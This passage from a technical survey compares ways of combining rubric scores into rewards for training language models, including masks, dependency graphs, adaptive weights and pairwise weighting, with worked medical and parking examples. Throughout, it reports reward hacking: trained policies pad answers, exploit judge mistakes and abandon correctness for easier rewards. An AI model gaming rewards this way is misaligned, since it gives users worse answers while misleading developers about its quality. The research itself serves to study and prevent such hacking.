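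### What grouping leaves unsolved

ProRubric scored 36.8, which is 17.3 points below the model's score before training. When the two judges compared medical answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose ProRubric's over the untrained model's in about two thirds of decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's in 80 percent.

One reason is that the groups' scores are still added together. In the preprint's example, a patient has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The 32 original items become four groups, with weights of 59 for recognising the emergency, 118 for possible causes, 36 for the expected tests and 20 for clear communication. An answer that fails to send the patient for urgent care but passes everything else gets 174 of 233 points, or 75 percent.

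The choice of groups also affects the scores, as the invented fever rubric shows. If the referral and the temperature item form one group and the other three items form another, answers A and B each pass one group of weight 6, so they tie at 0.50. If the referral is instead grouped with the list of things to note for the doctor, B still gets 0.50 without a referral, but A, the curt answer, fails both groups and gets zero, losing credit for its referral because it left out the list, a minor item.

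The effect of the weighted sum also varied by subject. For this comparison, the researchers used a broader measure of appropriateness, with four general criteria such as relevance and lack of repetition, on 200 prompts per subject. The table gives the change from the untrained 4B model and the reward the weighted sum gave before training for naming an item.

| Subject | Weighted sum | ProRubric | Reward for naming an item |
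|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 |

In science, naming an item earned nothing because the rubrics required derivations, yet appropriateness still fell. The researchers attribute the drop to the policy adding correct but unrequested material, which raised the science reward by 10.8 points. Grouping the items word for word or scoring them holistically recovered at most 3.2 points in science, while ProRubric recovered 7.5, so the rewriting seems to have mattered there. But unrequested material raised the reward even more in writing, where appropriateness rose, and the researchers have no firm explanation for that. The science rubrics were also much shorter than the others, averaging 7.5 items, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric.

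Longer science answers may not be worse. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the weighted-sum model's science answers in 262 of 300 blind comparisons, although it had marked the same model down for redundancy. A reader who wants a complete survey may share that preference, though the parent of a feverish baby probably would not.

### Missing criteria as a rival explanation

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had reported a similar reversal in May, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, and explained it differently. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a weighted sum, also on RubricHub rubrics, and assessed it with a panel of three stronger models. Even when training used a good judge, the panel preferred the trained medical model on 85.8 percent of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent when it didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained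 model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to the rubrics, whose writers can list facts that an answer should contain but can't list every way it could be misleading, bloated or wrong. The researchers sorted 12,956 rubric items and found that 90.2 percent of the weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6 percent went to items that checked for errors or unwanted content. During training, the pass rate on the first kind rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the rate on the second fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. Answers also grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and contained more false claims.

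They call this evidence correlational, and they ran each configuration with only one seed. As next steps they suggest changing the weights of different kinds of item and adding criteria against specific faults. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tried a version of each. The new weights did not help. In the other test, the researchers added one criterion to every rubric, asking the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Here is the resulting appropriateness of the 4B model:

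| | Original criteria | With the added criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

Grouping the same items word for word raised appropriateness to 34.9, so missing criteria can't be the whole explanation. Adding one criterion to the sum helped almost as much, even though other items could make up for failing it, so offsetting can't be the whole explanation either. Together, ProRubric and the added criterion gained 17.1 points, close to the 19.0-point sum of their separate gains, so they seem to address largely different problems.

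The edits made before training support this division. Grouping the items without rewording them or adding criteria removed the reward for naming one, but did little about needless tests, which no item forbade. Adding the new criterion to the weighted sum changed the reward for a needless test from +0.3 to −4.6, but left a reward of +3.0 for naming an item. The preprint's claim that aggregation is the weak point is therefore too broad, and its method repairs some omissions through the failure clauses.

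The added criterion is not a perfectly fair test of the rival explanation either. It asks for nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria, and it carried between a sixth and a third of the total weight. The training judge also applied it badly. The researchers had DeepSeek-V4-Pro check a sample of the judge's "fail" verdicts on the untrained model's answers, and it rated about half of them unjustified. A more accurate set of missing criteria might have recovered more than 8.2 points. *RubricArmor* (2026) takes this approach, repairing defects in rubrics before training.

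The judge's mistakes are a third possible cause. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, the judge's biases and random noise, and defines reward hacking as training that increases the part due to bias. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures hacking by the gap between the training judge's scores and those of a stronger judge. Its method keeps the weighted sum but leaves out some criteria at random, so the policy can't adapt to a fixed list.

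Such a gap also grew in the September experiment. Before training, Doubao-lite passed the 4B model on 27.5 percent of the physicians' criteria that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed it on. After training with the weighted sum, the share was about 45 percent. Some of the measured fall in appropriateness may therefore come from answers that suit one family of judges, although the blind comparisons suggest that the fall was real.

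Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the items for which a policy had just started to get credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of these items that all three panel members rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent over medical training. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent. The most common mistake, in about a third of 53,447 cases, was to pass an item that required two things when the answer contained only one. The stronger judge made far fewer mistakes, but the different kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions. A conjunctive group is an item with many parts, so a judge that overlooks a missing part awards the weight of the whole group.

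## Rewards that put essential criteria first

In the medical experiment, tripling the weights of critical items did not help. A developer can instead build the priority into the aggregation rule, so that an answer gets no credit for non-essential criteria until it meets the essential ones. Researchers at Huawei did this in May 2026 for a model that answers questions about images.

### A weighted sum behind a gate

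Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a method called RLR3 in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*. Several large models draft a rubric for each question, and another step merges the drafts. Essential items cover the core of what the user asked, while additional items cover relevant details, background and intermediate steps. Each item also has a weight from 1 to 3. If an item has a checkable value, such as a time or a number, a language model only copies that value from the answer, and a program compares it with the target. A judge scores the other items 0, 0.5 or 1.

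The reward starts as the weighted sum r of these scores, which a mask m then multiplies:

reward = m × r

The mask is 0 if the answer fails one essential item (a score below 0.5) or only partly meets two (at least 0.5 but less than 1). Otherwise it is 1. A second mask does the same for faults of form, such as endless repetition.

Suppose a driver photographs a parking sign and asks whether she may park there now, and for how long. The rubric has one essential item for each question, with weight 3. Three additional items, with weights 2, 1 and 1, cover the price, the rules for permit holders and the payment machine. These are four possible answers:

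| | May she park? | For how long? | Additional items | Share of the 10 points | Reward after the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 1 | 1 | none | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Answer 2 | 1 | 0.5 | all | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Answer 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | all | 0.70 | 0 |
| Answer 4 | 0 | 1 | all | 0.70 | 0 |

Answer 1 is the only one that fully answers both questions, but it has the lowest weighted sum. If GRPO sampled these four answers as a group, training on the plain sum would make answer 1 less likely, because it scores below the group average of 0.71. With the mask, the average falls to 0.36. Answers 1 and 2 score above that, so they become more likely and the other two become less likely.

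This is a conjunctive rule followed by a weighted sum. The essential items determine which answers earn anything, and the weighted sum ranks those that pass. The rule isn't lexicographic, because answer 2 beats answer 1 despite doing worse on an essential item. It also differs from a veto in ELECTRE, which can leave two alternatives incomparable, whereas the mask gives every answer a score.

Before adding up the scores, Yu and colleagues stretch those on each item within the group of sampled answers, so that small differences count for more. If every answer clears a threshold on an item but the scores differ, the lowest becomes 0.5 and the highest 1. Suppose the essential items are two passages to transcribe, and the answers in a group score between 0.95 and 0.99 on each. Under these formulas, an answer with 0.98 on both gets 0.875 on both after stretching. It then counts as only partly meeting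 two essential items, so the mask sets its reward to zero. If every answer in the group had scored 0.98, the same answer would have received full marks.

### What the Huawei results can show

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model that reads images and text, on three public collections of questions. They compared RLR3 with the usual method for questions that have a checkable answer, which rewards only that answer. The untrained model averaged 73.5 over 15 benchmarks in mathematics, counting, charts and documents. After training, the averages were:

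| Training questions | Final answer only | RLR3 |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

With the ViRL questions, RLR3 did better on ten benchmarks and worse on four. For both methods, the researchers reported results from the saved version of the model with the best average on these same benchmarks, which probably inflates both methods' scores.

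These results don't isolate the effect of the mask, because the two methods also differ in the rubric and the stretching, and Yu and colleagues don't report a run with the same rubrics and a plain weighted sum. Their ablations, which remove one component at a time, cover only the judge. The rubrics in the judge's training data averaged about three items, so a policy had much less to gain from minor items than with the thirty-item medical rubrics.

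The ablations still matter for gates, because a gate makes each verdict on an essential item more consequential. The trained judge was right on 95.0 percent of items but got every item right for only 87.3 percent of answers. The team also wrote answers designed to earn undeserved credit. One described at length how a power station makes steam but never named the boiler, which the question asked for. A judge that scored the item directly gave full credit for "the main heat exchange vessel", while the program gave zero because it found no name to check. Across such adversarial answers, undeserved credit fell from 21.2 to 18.0 percent of cases when programs did the checking, which is still high for a gate, where one mistaken pass can release the reward for everything else.

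### Why the easier criterion wins

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, explain mathematically why a policy may drop the main task when a reward also pays for something easier. Let J(π) be the average combined reward of a policy π, and J\*(π) its average true reward, meaning the reward that the developer really cares about. They say that a combined reward exhibits multi-reward hacking if, for every policy π_f that maximises J, there is another policy π with

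J(π_f) > J(π) and J\*(π_f) < J\*(π)

Training thus prefers π_f, while the developer would prefer π. Each separate reward may be perfectly sound, since the definition concerns only their combination.

Their main theorem is about a small model with two pass/fail rewards, a primary one such as correctness and an auxiliary one such as brevity. The policy chooses among three kinds of answer. The first earns neither reward. The second favours the auxiliary reward, always earning it and earning the primary reward with probability η. The third favours the primary reward, earning it with probability η + (1 − η)ρ and earning the auxiliary reward with probability η. Here η measures how compatible the two goals are, and ρ measures how reliably the policy can do the main task.

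Suppose the combined reward is symmetric in the two rewards, higher for one success than for none, and never lower for two than for one. If η and ρ are both below 1, then by the theorem GRPO drives the probability of the auxiliary-favouring answer to 1, regardless of which answer was more likely at the start. The proof uses the average update and leaves out random variation between groups.

When η = 0.1, ρ = 0.9 and the rewards are added, the primary-favouring answer is correct 91 percent of the time and brief 10 percent of the time, for an average reward of 1.01. The auxiliary-favouring answer is correct only 10 percent of the time but always brief, for a higher average of 1.10. Preferring the second answer is hacking if the developer cares only about correctness, but not if brevity is worth as much to the developer as correctness, because the developer would then agree with the result.

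Unequal weights fall outside the theorem, but the same model shows what they would have to do. With weight w for the primary reward and 1 for the auxiliary one, the primary-favouring answer has the higher average reward only if

w > 1/ρ

A policy that can do the main task 90 percent of the time needs a weight of just over 1.1, while one that can do it 2 percent of the time needs a weight above 50. The right weight therefore depends on the policy as well as on the developer's values, and it changes as the policy learns. This fits the experiments by Li and colleagues, in which lowering the auxiliary weight delayed the collapse without preventing it, and a weight that was safe for one size of model failed for another.

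Their remedy, trust-anchored gating, counts the auxiliary reward only when the answer also earns the primary one. The reward primary × (1 + auxiliary) does this. In the example, the primary-favouring answer then averages 1.01 and the other 0.20. In the model, the primary-favouring answer wins under the gate whenever ρ is above zero, so nobody has to estimate how hard the task is. To choose the gate, Li and colleagues briefly train on each reward alone and pick the one that changes the policy least, reasoning that rewards with shortcuts cause large changes. This method picked correctness in every setting they tried.

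Qwen3-4B trained on the plain sum of rewards for correctness and brevity solved 22.0 percent of mathematics problems in at least one of four attempts. Trained with the gate, it solved 58.1 percent, and its answers were 44 percent shorter than when it was trained on correctness alone. This is an easier case than a rubric full of judgments, because the gate was a checkable fact and there was only one other reward.

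### Withholding credit through a graph

Some rubric items make sense only if another item is satisfied. An answer may earn a point for concluding that low potassium is not the cause of a patient's cramps, even though it misread the potassium level. The same problem arose when a weighted sum gave credit for leak sensors in a repository no one could enter. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses it with a graph for each rubric, in which a language model draws arrows from prerequisites to the items that depend on them.

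If a judge gives item i a probability pᵢ of being met, the method, called GEAR, replaces it with

qᵢ = pᵢ × product of (qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)λⱼ), over the prerequisites j of item i

λⱼ is the share of credit an item keeps when its prerequisite fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for a condition that determines whether the item applies. The reward is the weighted sum of the q values. If a strong prerequisite has a 0.3 probability of being met, a dependent item that the answer certainly meets keeps 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 44 percent, of its credit.

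Unlike the Huawei team, Lv and colleagues ran a comparison in which only the aggregation differs. They trained two models on medical, writing and legal tasks with the same rubrics, judge and training budget. The table gives scores averaged over the three benchmarks and three runs. Hard gating uses the same graph but removes all credit when a prerequisite fails.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
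|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gating | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Hard gating did worse than the sum. Lv and colleagues suggest that it discards valid partial credit when the judge's verdict is uncertain. On human-labelled cases, hard gating kept only 23 percent of the credit that dependent items deserved, while GEAR kept 65 percent. An automatic version of the measure gives 19 and 27 percent, so GEAR may also withhold much of the credit it should give. The Qwen model scored 65.6 when the graph's arrows were placed at random, which suggests that GEAR's gain comes from the content of the graph and not just from smaller rewards.

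The result does not transfer directly to Huawei's mask, because hard gating here removed credit only from the dependent items, used graphs with about eleven arrows per medical rubric, and relied on a small judge. Still, given this result, it isn't safe to assume that a strict rule beats a sum. Together with the success of Li and colleagues' gate, the result suggests that strict rules work best with a few gates that a program or a very good judge can check.

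Rubric writers can get about half of GEAR's benefit while still adding scores as usual, by writing each prerequisite into the item that depends on it (e.g. "correctly interprets the potassium level and concludes that…"). When Lv and colleagues did this, the average over both models rose from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR.

### Magnifying low scores

A gentler approach is to bend the scores before adding them. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, took the idea from economics, where an extra loaf of bread is worth a great deal to someone starving and little to someone with a full larder. They choose a threshold τ for what counts as satisfactory. In the version that worked best, a score x becomes

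- 2(x − τ) if x is at or below τ;
- ln(x − τ + 1) if x is above it.

They trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on the sum of two learned scores, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. They transformed only the harmlessness score, with τ set to 0. Suppose one answer scores 7 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness, and another scores 1.5 and 1. Without the transformation, the harmful answer has the higher total, 4 to 2.5. With it, the safe answer has the higher total, 2.2 to 1.

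This is an additive model with a curved value function, like the one the Nirex group drew for radiation doses, and it is still compensatory. If the harmful answer scored 9 for helpfulness instead of 7, it would win again, by 3 to 2.2. Below the threshold, two extra points of helpfulness make up for each lost point of harmlessness, no matter how low the harmlessness score already is. Under a geometric mean, the helpfulness needed to make up for each lost point keeps rising as the harmlessness score approaches zero. On a pass/fail item, the transformation can only change the distance between the two levels, which is the same as changing the item's weight.

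A larger Gemma model compared the new model's answers with those of a model trained on the plain sum. Excluding ties, it judged the new model more harmless in 75 percent of comparisons and more helpful in 52 percent. The model trained on the plain sum had learned some odd habits, such as adding a disclaimer that it was not a doctor when asked what besides food makes up a culture. The doubled penalty mattered more than the flattening above the threshold. When the new model was trained without the penalty, the judge preferred its helpfulness only 27 percent of the time, counting ties as half, because it often avoided answering. Maura-Rivero and colleagues compared their method only with an equally weighted sum, so simply giving harmlessness more weight might have achieved part of the gain.

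### Moving the weights during training

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, keep the weighted sum but change its weights during training. They first tested a fixed sum, giving a Qwen3-4B model equally weighted rewards for the right answer to a mathematics problem, the right format and a limited length. In five training steps, the model's total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while its accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. It had begun to write short, correctly formatted, wrong answers, which earn two of the three points.

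Their method, adaptive multi-reward projection or AMRP, multiplies three signals to set each reward's weight. The signals are high when the reward's average lags behind the others, varies a lot, or has stopped improving. The first is

softplus(5 × (average of all rewards − average of this one))

where softplus(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ), a smooth curve that stays near zero for negative z and then rises almost in a straight line. The weights are rescaled so that they average 1, and a developer can multiply them by fixed priorities.

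Training with fixed equal weights lowered the model's average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks from 55.9 to 37.5 percent, while training with AMRP raised it to 60.7 percent. However, scores for format and length fell from about 94 to 70 with AMRP, and the plain average of the three scores was higher under fixed weights. With a second model, AMRP raised accuracy only from 15.9 to 18.6 percent. In open-ended conversation, where helpfulness, correctness and coherence tend to rise together, AMRP made a difference of less than one point. This agrees with the older finding that weights matter little when criteria are positively correlated.

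Yuan and colleagues also tried fixed weights of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 for each of the two minor criteria, which gave an accuracy of 45.9 percent. With those weights, a wrong answer that met both minor criteria earned as much as a right one that met neither. They did not report a fixed weight large enough to put accuracy strictly first.

The table applies these rules to the two answers about the feverish baby to show how differently the rules treat a priority. Answer A is curt but includes the referral, while answer B includes everything except the referral. For AMRP, the table uses only the first signal and treats the rubric's original weights as the developer's priorities.

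| Rule | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Huawei's mask, with the referral as the only essential item | 0.50 | 0 |
| GEAR, if the list of things to note for the doctor strongly depends on the referral | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| GEAR, if all four other items strongly depend on it | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| AMRP, when 20% of recent answers have a referral and 95% pass each other item | 0.85 | 0.20 |
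| AMRP, when recent answers pass every item equally often | 0.50 | 0.67 |

GEAR represents dependence between items rather than their importance. An annotator has good reason to link the doctor's notes to the referral but little reason to link plain words to it, so B would probably still win. AMRP protects the referral only while the policy is bad at including it. Once referrals are as common as the other items, the old trade-off returns. AMRP also gives a lagging item the same protection whether it is essential or trivial, much as the geometric mean made a dollar in Zimbabwe worth more than a year of life because income was the lowest score. The mask is the only one of these rules under which B can never make up for the missing referral.

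### When every answer gets zero

The mask's strictness creates a problem that a committee choosing a site would not have. A committee that rejects every bid can ask for new ones, and the bidders can read the reasons. If the mask gives zero to every answer in a group, GRPO learns nothing from that group, as with any conjunctive rule. With eight answers per group, the chance of this depends on how often the policy passes the gate:

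| Answers that pass the gate | Groups in which all eight get zero |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 5% | 66% |
| 1% | 92% |

A gate is therefore least informative where the policy most needs to improve. A less obvious loss of information occurs when exactly one of the eight answers passes. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is proportional to that answer's reward, so the size of the reward cancels out. The policy is pushed as strongly towards an answer that barely passes as towards a perfect one, and as strongly away from a near miss as from nonsense.

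Yu and colleagues trained only on questions for which at least one of eight answers from the untrained model got no credit on an essential item. This filter drops questions the model already handles but keeps those on which all eight answers fail. The model's average rubric score on the remaining questions was between 0.31 and 0.42, so it presumably passed the gate fairly often. The filter would not be enough for a harder set of questions, on which the model would rarely pass.

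Failed answers could keep a tenth of their weighted sum, which would give answers 3 and 4 about the parking sign 0.07 each, well below the answers that pass. But if all the answers in a group fail, dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the small differences between them to full size, so the policy learns from the plain weighted sum again. It may then be rewarded for adding the price of parking to a wrong answer. Giving failed answers credit only for the essential items they meet would avoid this, although the policy would still learn nothing from a group that met none of them.

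### Averaging before or after combining

A policy produces many answers, so a developer can either combine each answer's criterion scores and then average the results, or average the scores on each criterion and then combine the averages. The order makes no difference for a weighted sum with fixed weights, but for other rules it can reverse which of two policies scores higher.

Suppose a judge grades answers from 0 to 1 on correctness and clarity. Half of one policy's answers are correct but almost unreadable, scoring 1 on correctness and 0.1 on clarity. The other half are clear but wrong, with the scores reversed. A second policy always scores 0.5 on both.

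| Rule | Alternating policy | Steady policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two scores, in either order | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Geometric mean of each answer, then averaged | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Geometric mean of the average scores | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Answers with at least 0.5 on both criteria | none | all |
| Average scores of at least 0.5 on both criteria | yes | yes |

Applying rules to averages can't reveal that every answer from the first policy is bad in some way. The Human Development Index has the same limitation, since it combines national averages rather than individual people's outcomes. A parent who asks about a fever gets one answer, and the clarity of somebody else's answer doesn't make up for an error in hers. Here the developer should combine each answer's scores before averaging across answers, as Li and colleagues do in their definition and as GRPO normally does.

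AMRP partly takes the opposite approach, because it sets its weights from averages over a batch of answers. Under the alternating policy, both criteria would have the same average, variation and progress, so AMRP would leave their weights equal. The policy's lopsided answers would still receive higher rewards than balanced ones.

A developer may care about average scores over many answers rather than the scores of each one. For example, they may want a model that recommends novels to cover several genres over many conversations, without squeezing every genre into each reply. A reward for single answers cannot express this preference. A policy's average reward is the sum of each answer's probability times its reward, so always giving the highest-scoring answer is at least as good as any mixture. Suppose only two answers are possible, with scores of (1, 0) and (0, 1) on two criteria. If the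 developer takes the geometric mean of each answer's scores and then averages over answers, every policy gets zero. If the developer averages each criterion over answers first and then takes the geometric mean, giving each answer half the time yields 0.5, while always giving the same answer yields zero.

### A test in which aggregation hardly mattered

Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, reached a conclusion in October 2026 that seems to contradict much of this. They studied rubrics as a way of telling which of two answers is better. They kept the items and the verdicts fixed and changed only how the scores were combined, either in one flat list or up a tree of broader headings, and with two ways of setting the weights. These are the shares of pairs that each scheme ranked correctly, with two different judges:

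| Scheme | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Llama-3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 73.2% | 73.0% |
| Tree | 72.6% | 71.3% |
| Flat list, other weights | 72.2% | 73.3% |
| Tree, other weights | 72.5% | 71.3% |

No scheme improved on the flat list by more than 0.3 points, and Qian and colleagues conclude that effort is better spent on improving the items. But in a separate comparison, they raised accuracy only from 48.1 to 49.9 percent by choosing items for both their meaning and their behaviour on sample answers.

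The comparison tested weights and hierarchy, not gates or vetoes, so it offers little evidence about whether a missing essential should cancel everything else. It also evaluated existing answers, which no one had written to score well under any of the four schemes. Robyn Dawes's equal weights succeeded under the same condition. Yuan and colleagues' model, by contrast, was trained to write answers that earned the reward, and its accuracy was 18 points lower with equal weights.

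## Setting weights for rubric items

Most rubric rewards are weighted sums, so each item needs a weight. Many developers weight every item equally, and others ask a language model for each item's weight. In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) instead have a language model compare the items two at a time, then turn the comparisons into weights with the eigenvector calculation from Saaty's analytic hierarchy process.

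Equal weights can give a wrong answer a higher score than a correct one. For example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France might have three items: naming Paris, including a heading, and ending with a friendly closing. An answer that only names Paris scores 0.33, while an answer with the wrong city, a heading, and a friendly closing scores 0.67.

### Comparing items in pairs

The method, Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting (ICW), has four steps:

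1. For every pair of items, the model reads the user's question and the whole rubric, then picks the more important item or neither. It does this twice, with the two items in opposite orders.
2. If it picks the same item both times, a program records that item as α times as important as the other, where α is a fixed number above 1. Otherwise it records the two as equal.
3. The program computes Saaty's consistency ratio. If the ratio exceeds a chosen limit, the model repeats all the comparisons with its earlier verdicts and reasons in view, and the program keeps the new set only if its ratio is lower.
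4. The principal eigenvector of the resulting matrix gives the weights.

With α = 3, the Paris rubric gives this matrix:

| | Right capital | Heading | Friendly closing | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right capital | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Heading | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Friendly closing | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |

The correct answer now wins by 0.60 to 0.40, but only because α is larger than the number of minor items. The two answers would tie with α = 2, or with α = 3 and three minor items. In the fever rubric, suppose the referral ranks above the other four items, which rank equally. Answer A (the curt one with the referral) then earns α + 1 units and answer B earns 4, so A wins only if α exceeds 3.

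The fixed α also means that no item can weigh more than α² times another, because two rows of the matrix can differ by a factor of at most α² in any column. The Nirex model had one weight about 230 times another, which would need an α above 15. With thirty items in a strict order of importance and an α of 3, the top item gets about 8 percent of the total weight. ICW therefore has an equalising bias similar to the one people show when they set weights.

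The consistency check can also fail a ranking that has no contradictions. Suppose the model ranks three items in a clear order and α = 3. The first item should outweigh the third by 3 × 3 = 9, but the matrix can only record 3, so the consistency ratio is 0.12, above Saaty's usual limit of 0.1. Yang and colleagues prove that the eigenvector still puts the weights in the right order in such cases. But a matrix in which every pair is equal has a ratio of zero, so a model can always pass the check by rating all items as equally important.

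### Results on benchmarks and in training

Yang and colleagues tested the weights on six benchmarks whose questions each have two answers, one labeled as better. All the methods used the same items and pass/fail verdicts, so only the weights differed. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the better answer scored higher, with half credit for ties. RRD-WU ignores importance and reduces the weights of items whose verdicts are correlated.

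| Benchmark | Equal weights | Weights stated directly | RRD-WU | ICW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.0 | 79.5 |
| ResearchQA | 58.3 | 58.9 | 61.0 | 61.2 |
| JudgeBench | 76.2 | 77.0 | 77.2 | 78.3 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0 | 73.1 | 76.0 | 76.9 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5 | 80.2 | 81.5 | 81.8 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0 | 72.3 | 74.4 | 76.2 |
| Average | 73.0 | 73.2 | 74.7 | 75.7 |

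ICW came first on every benchmark, though its average lead over RRD-WU was only one point. Asking a model to state the weights directly was hardly better than using equal weights. ICW lost about two thirds of its gain when the model compared all the pairs in a single reply instead of one at a time. Yang and colleagues chose α and the consistency limit separately for each benchmark, which may have inflated the results, but ICW also beat equal weights in 23 of 24 further tests with four other judges.

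They then trained three small Qwen models with GRPO, using equal weights, ICW, RRD-WU and one other rival method. One of the tests was AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a model's answers beat a set of reference answers. These are the win rates in percent, after a correction for length:

| Policy | Untrained | Equal weights | RRD-WU | ICW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.7 | 19.1 | 20.4 | 23.5 |
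| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.1 | 33.8 | 36.5 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.1 | 43.7 | 45.8 | 46.4 |

Without the correction for length, training the 7B model with equal weights raised its win rate by 12.5 points instead of 3.8, so most of that gain seems to have come from longer answers. With ICW, the gain was 15.0 points without the correction and 7.6 with it. Better weights reduced the padding problem but did not remove it. The tests may also be biased, because GPT-4.1 both set the weights and judged the trained models' answers, so the policy may partly have learned GPT-4.1's preferences.

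### What a failed item costs

The experiments on human weighting found that "how important is rent?" has no definite answer until someone names a range of rents. ICW relies on a similar question about rubric items, but pass/fail scoring largely gives that question a definite meaning, because every item runs from fail to pass and no new answer can change that range. The instructions to the model also define importance in terms of this range, since failing a more important item "must cost more credit".

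The bottom of the scale remains vague. The judge in these experiments fails an item that an answer meets only in part, so "fail" covers everything from a slight gap to a disastrous error. Suppose an item asks for the correct dose of a medicine. If an answer omits the dose, the patient may just have to check the label, but if it gives ten times the dose, she may die. Say the first failure loses 4 points of real value and the second loses 20. If nine in ten failures are omissions, the average failure loses 5.6 points. If half are, it loses 12, so the right weight more than doubles although the rubric hasn't changed. ICW sets its weights from the question and the rubric alone, and instructs the model not to guess at candidate answers, so the weights can't account for which failures the policy produces or how they change during training.

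The comparisons also leave out the size of the difference. Swing weighting measures how much one move is worth compared with another, but ICW records the same α whether the model compares a referral with a heading or a heading with a friendly closing. This makes the question easier to answer reliably, but it discards the trade-off rate.

Another difficulty is that the instructions rank items tied to an explicit request above "generic quality". This ranking suits a user who asks for exactly three bullet points, but if a parent asks only how to take a baby's temperature, it might put the temperature item above the referral she didn't ask for. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the model may lack the knowledge to judge importance in fields such as healthcare, and suggest adding comparisons from experts.

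A rubric writer could make failures more uniform by dividing the dose item into one item for stating a dose and another for not stating a wrong dose. But adding items introduces the splitting bias.

### One property written as three items

People give an objective more weight when a list divides it into parts. In a rubric with equal weights, dividing an objective into several items automatically increases its weight. In Yang and colleagues' second example, which concerns longer opening or working hours, an answer that explains both benefits and drawbacks loses to a less informative one because the latter's recommendation satisfies three overlapping items.

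If a property has a share s of the total weight, and the rubric's author writes it as k items that each keep the original weight, its share becomes

ks / (1 + (k − 1)s)

One of ten equally weighted items has 10 percent of the total. Written as three items, the same property has 25 percent.

In the fever rubric, the item on the parent's worry could be split into three: the answer acknowledges the worry, has a warm tone and offers reassurance. Assume that B passes all three and A fails them all. Earlier, raising the referral's weight from 4 to 7 put A ahead by 0.60 to 0.53. If the referral stays at 7 and the three new items each have a weight of 2, B leads by 0.63 to 0.47, even though nobody has decided that comfort matters more.

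Pairwise comparison doesn't fix this, because each new item adds its own weight. If the referral again beats every other item and the rest are equal, A now needs an α above 5 to win, instead of above 3. The instructions tell the model to rank duplicates below distinct requirements. But even if it ranks all three worry items below the temperature, the notes for the doctor and the plain words, B wins by 0.67 to 0.49 with α = 3, whereas the two answers tied before the split.

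RRD-WU addresses the problem directly by giving less weight to items that answers tend to pass or fail together, which may be why it did nearly as well as ICW. But correlated items aren't always duplicates. A policy might include the referral and the list for the doctor in the same answers, and both items would then lose weight even though they matter for different reasons.

Another remedy is to fix the weights of broad categories before anyone writes the items. Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, do this in MBABench-2.0, a benchmark of 101 tasks in which AI agents build financial models from scratch. Finance experts wrote 129 pass/fail criteria in 12 categories and gave each category a fixed share of the score. Within a category, a criterion has a base weight of 12, 5, 2 or 1 according to its importance.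 Leaving aside a discount for nine criteria that an agent can largely meet with what the starting file already contains, its final weight is

base weight / (sum of base weights in the category) × category's share

| Category | Criteria | Share if all criteria counted equally | Fixed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3 | 2.3% | 19.0% |
| Formulas | 10 | 7.8% | 12.0% |
| Error checks | 14 | 10.9% | 13.0% |
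| Structure | 27 | 20.9% | 14.0% |
| Formatting | 36 | 27.9% | 9.5% |
| Seven others | 39 | 30.2% | 32.5% |

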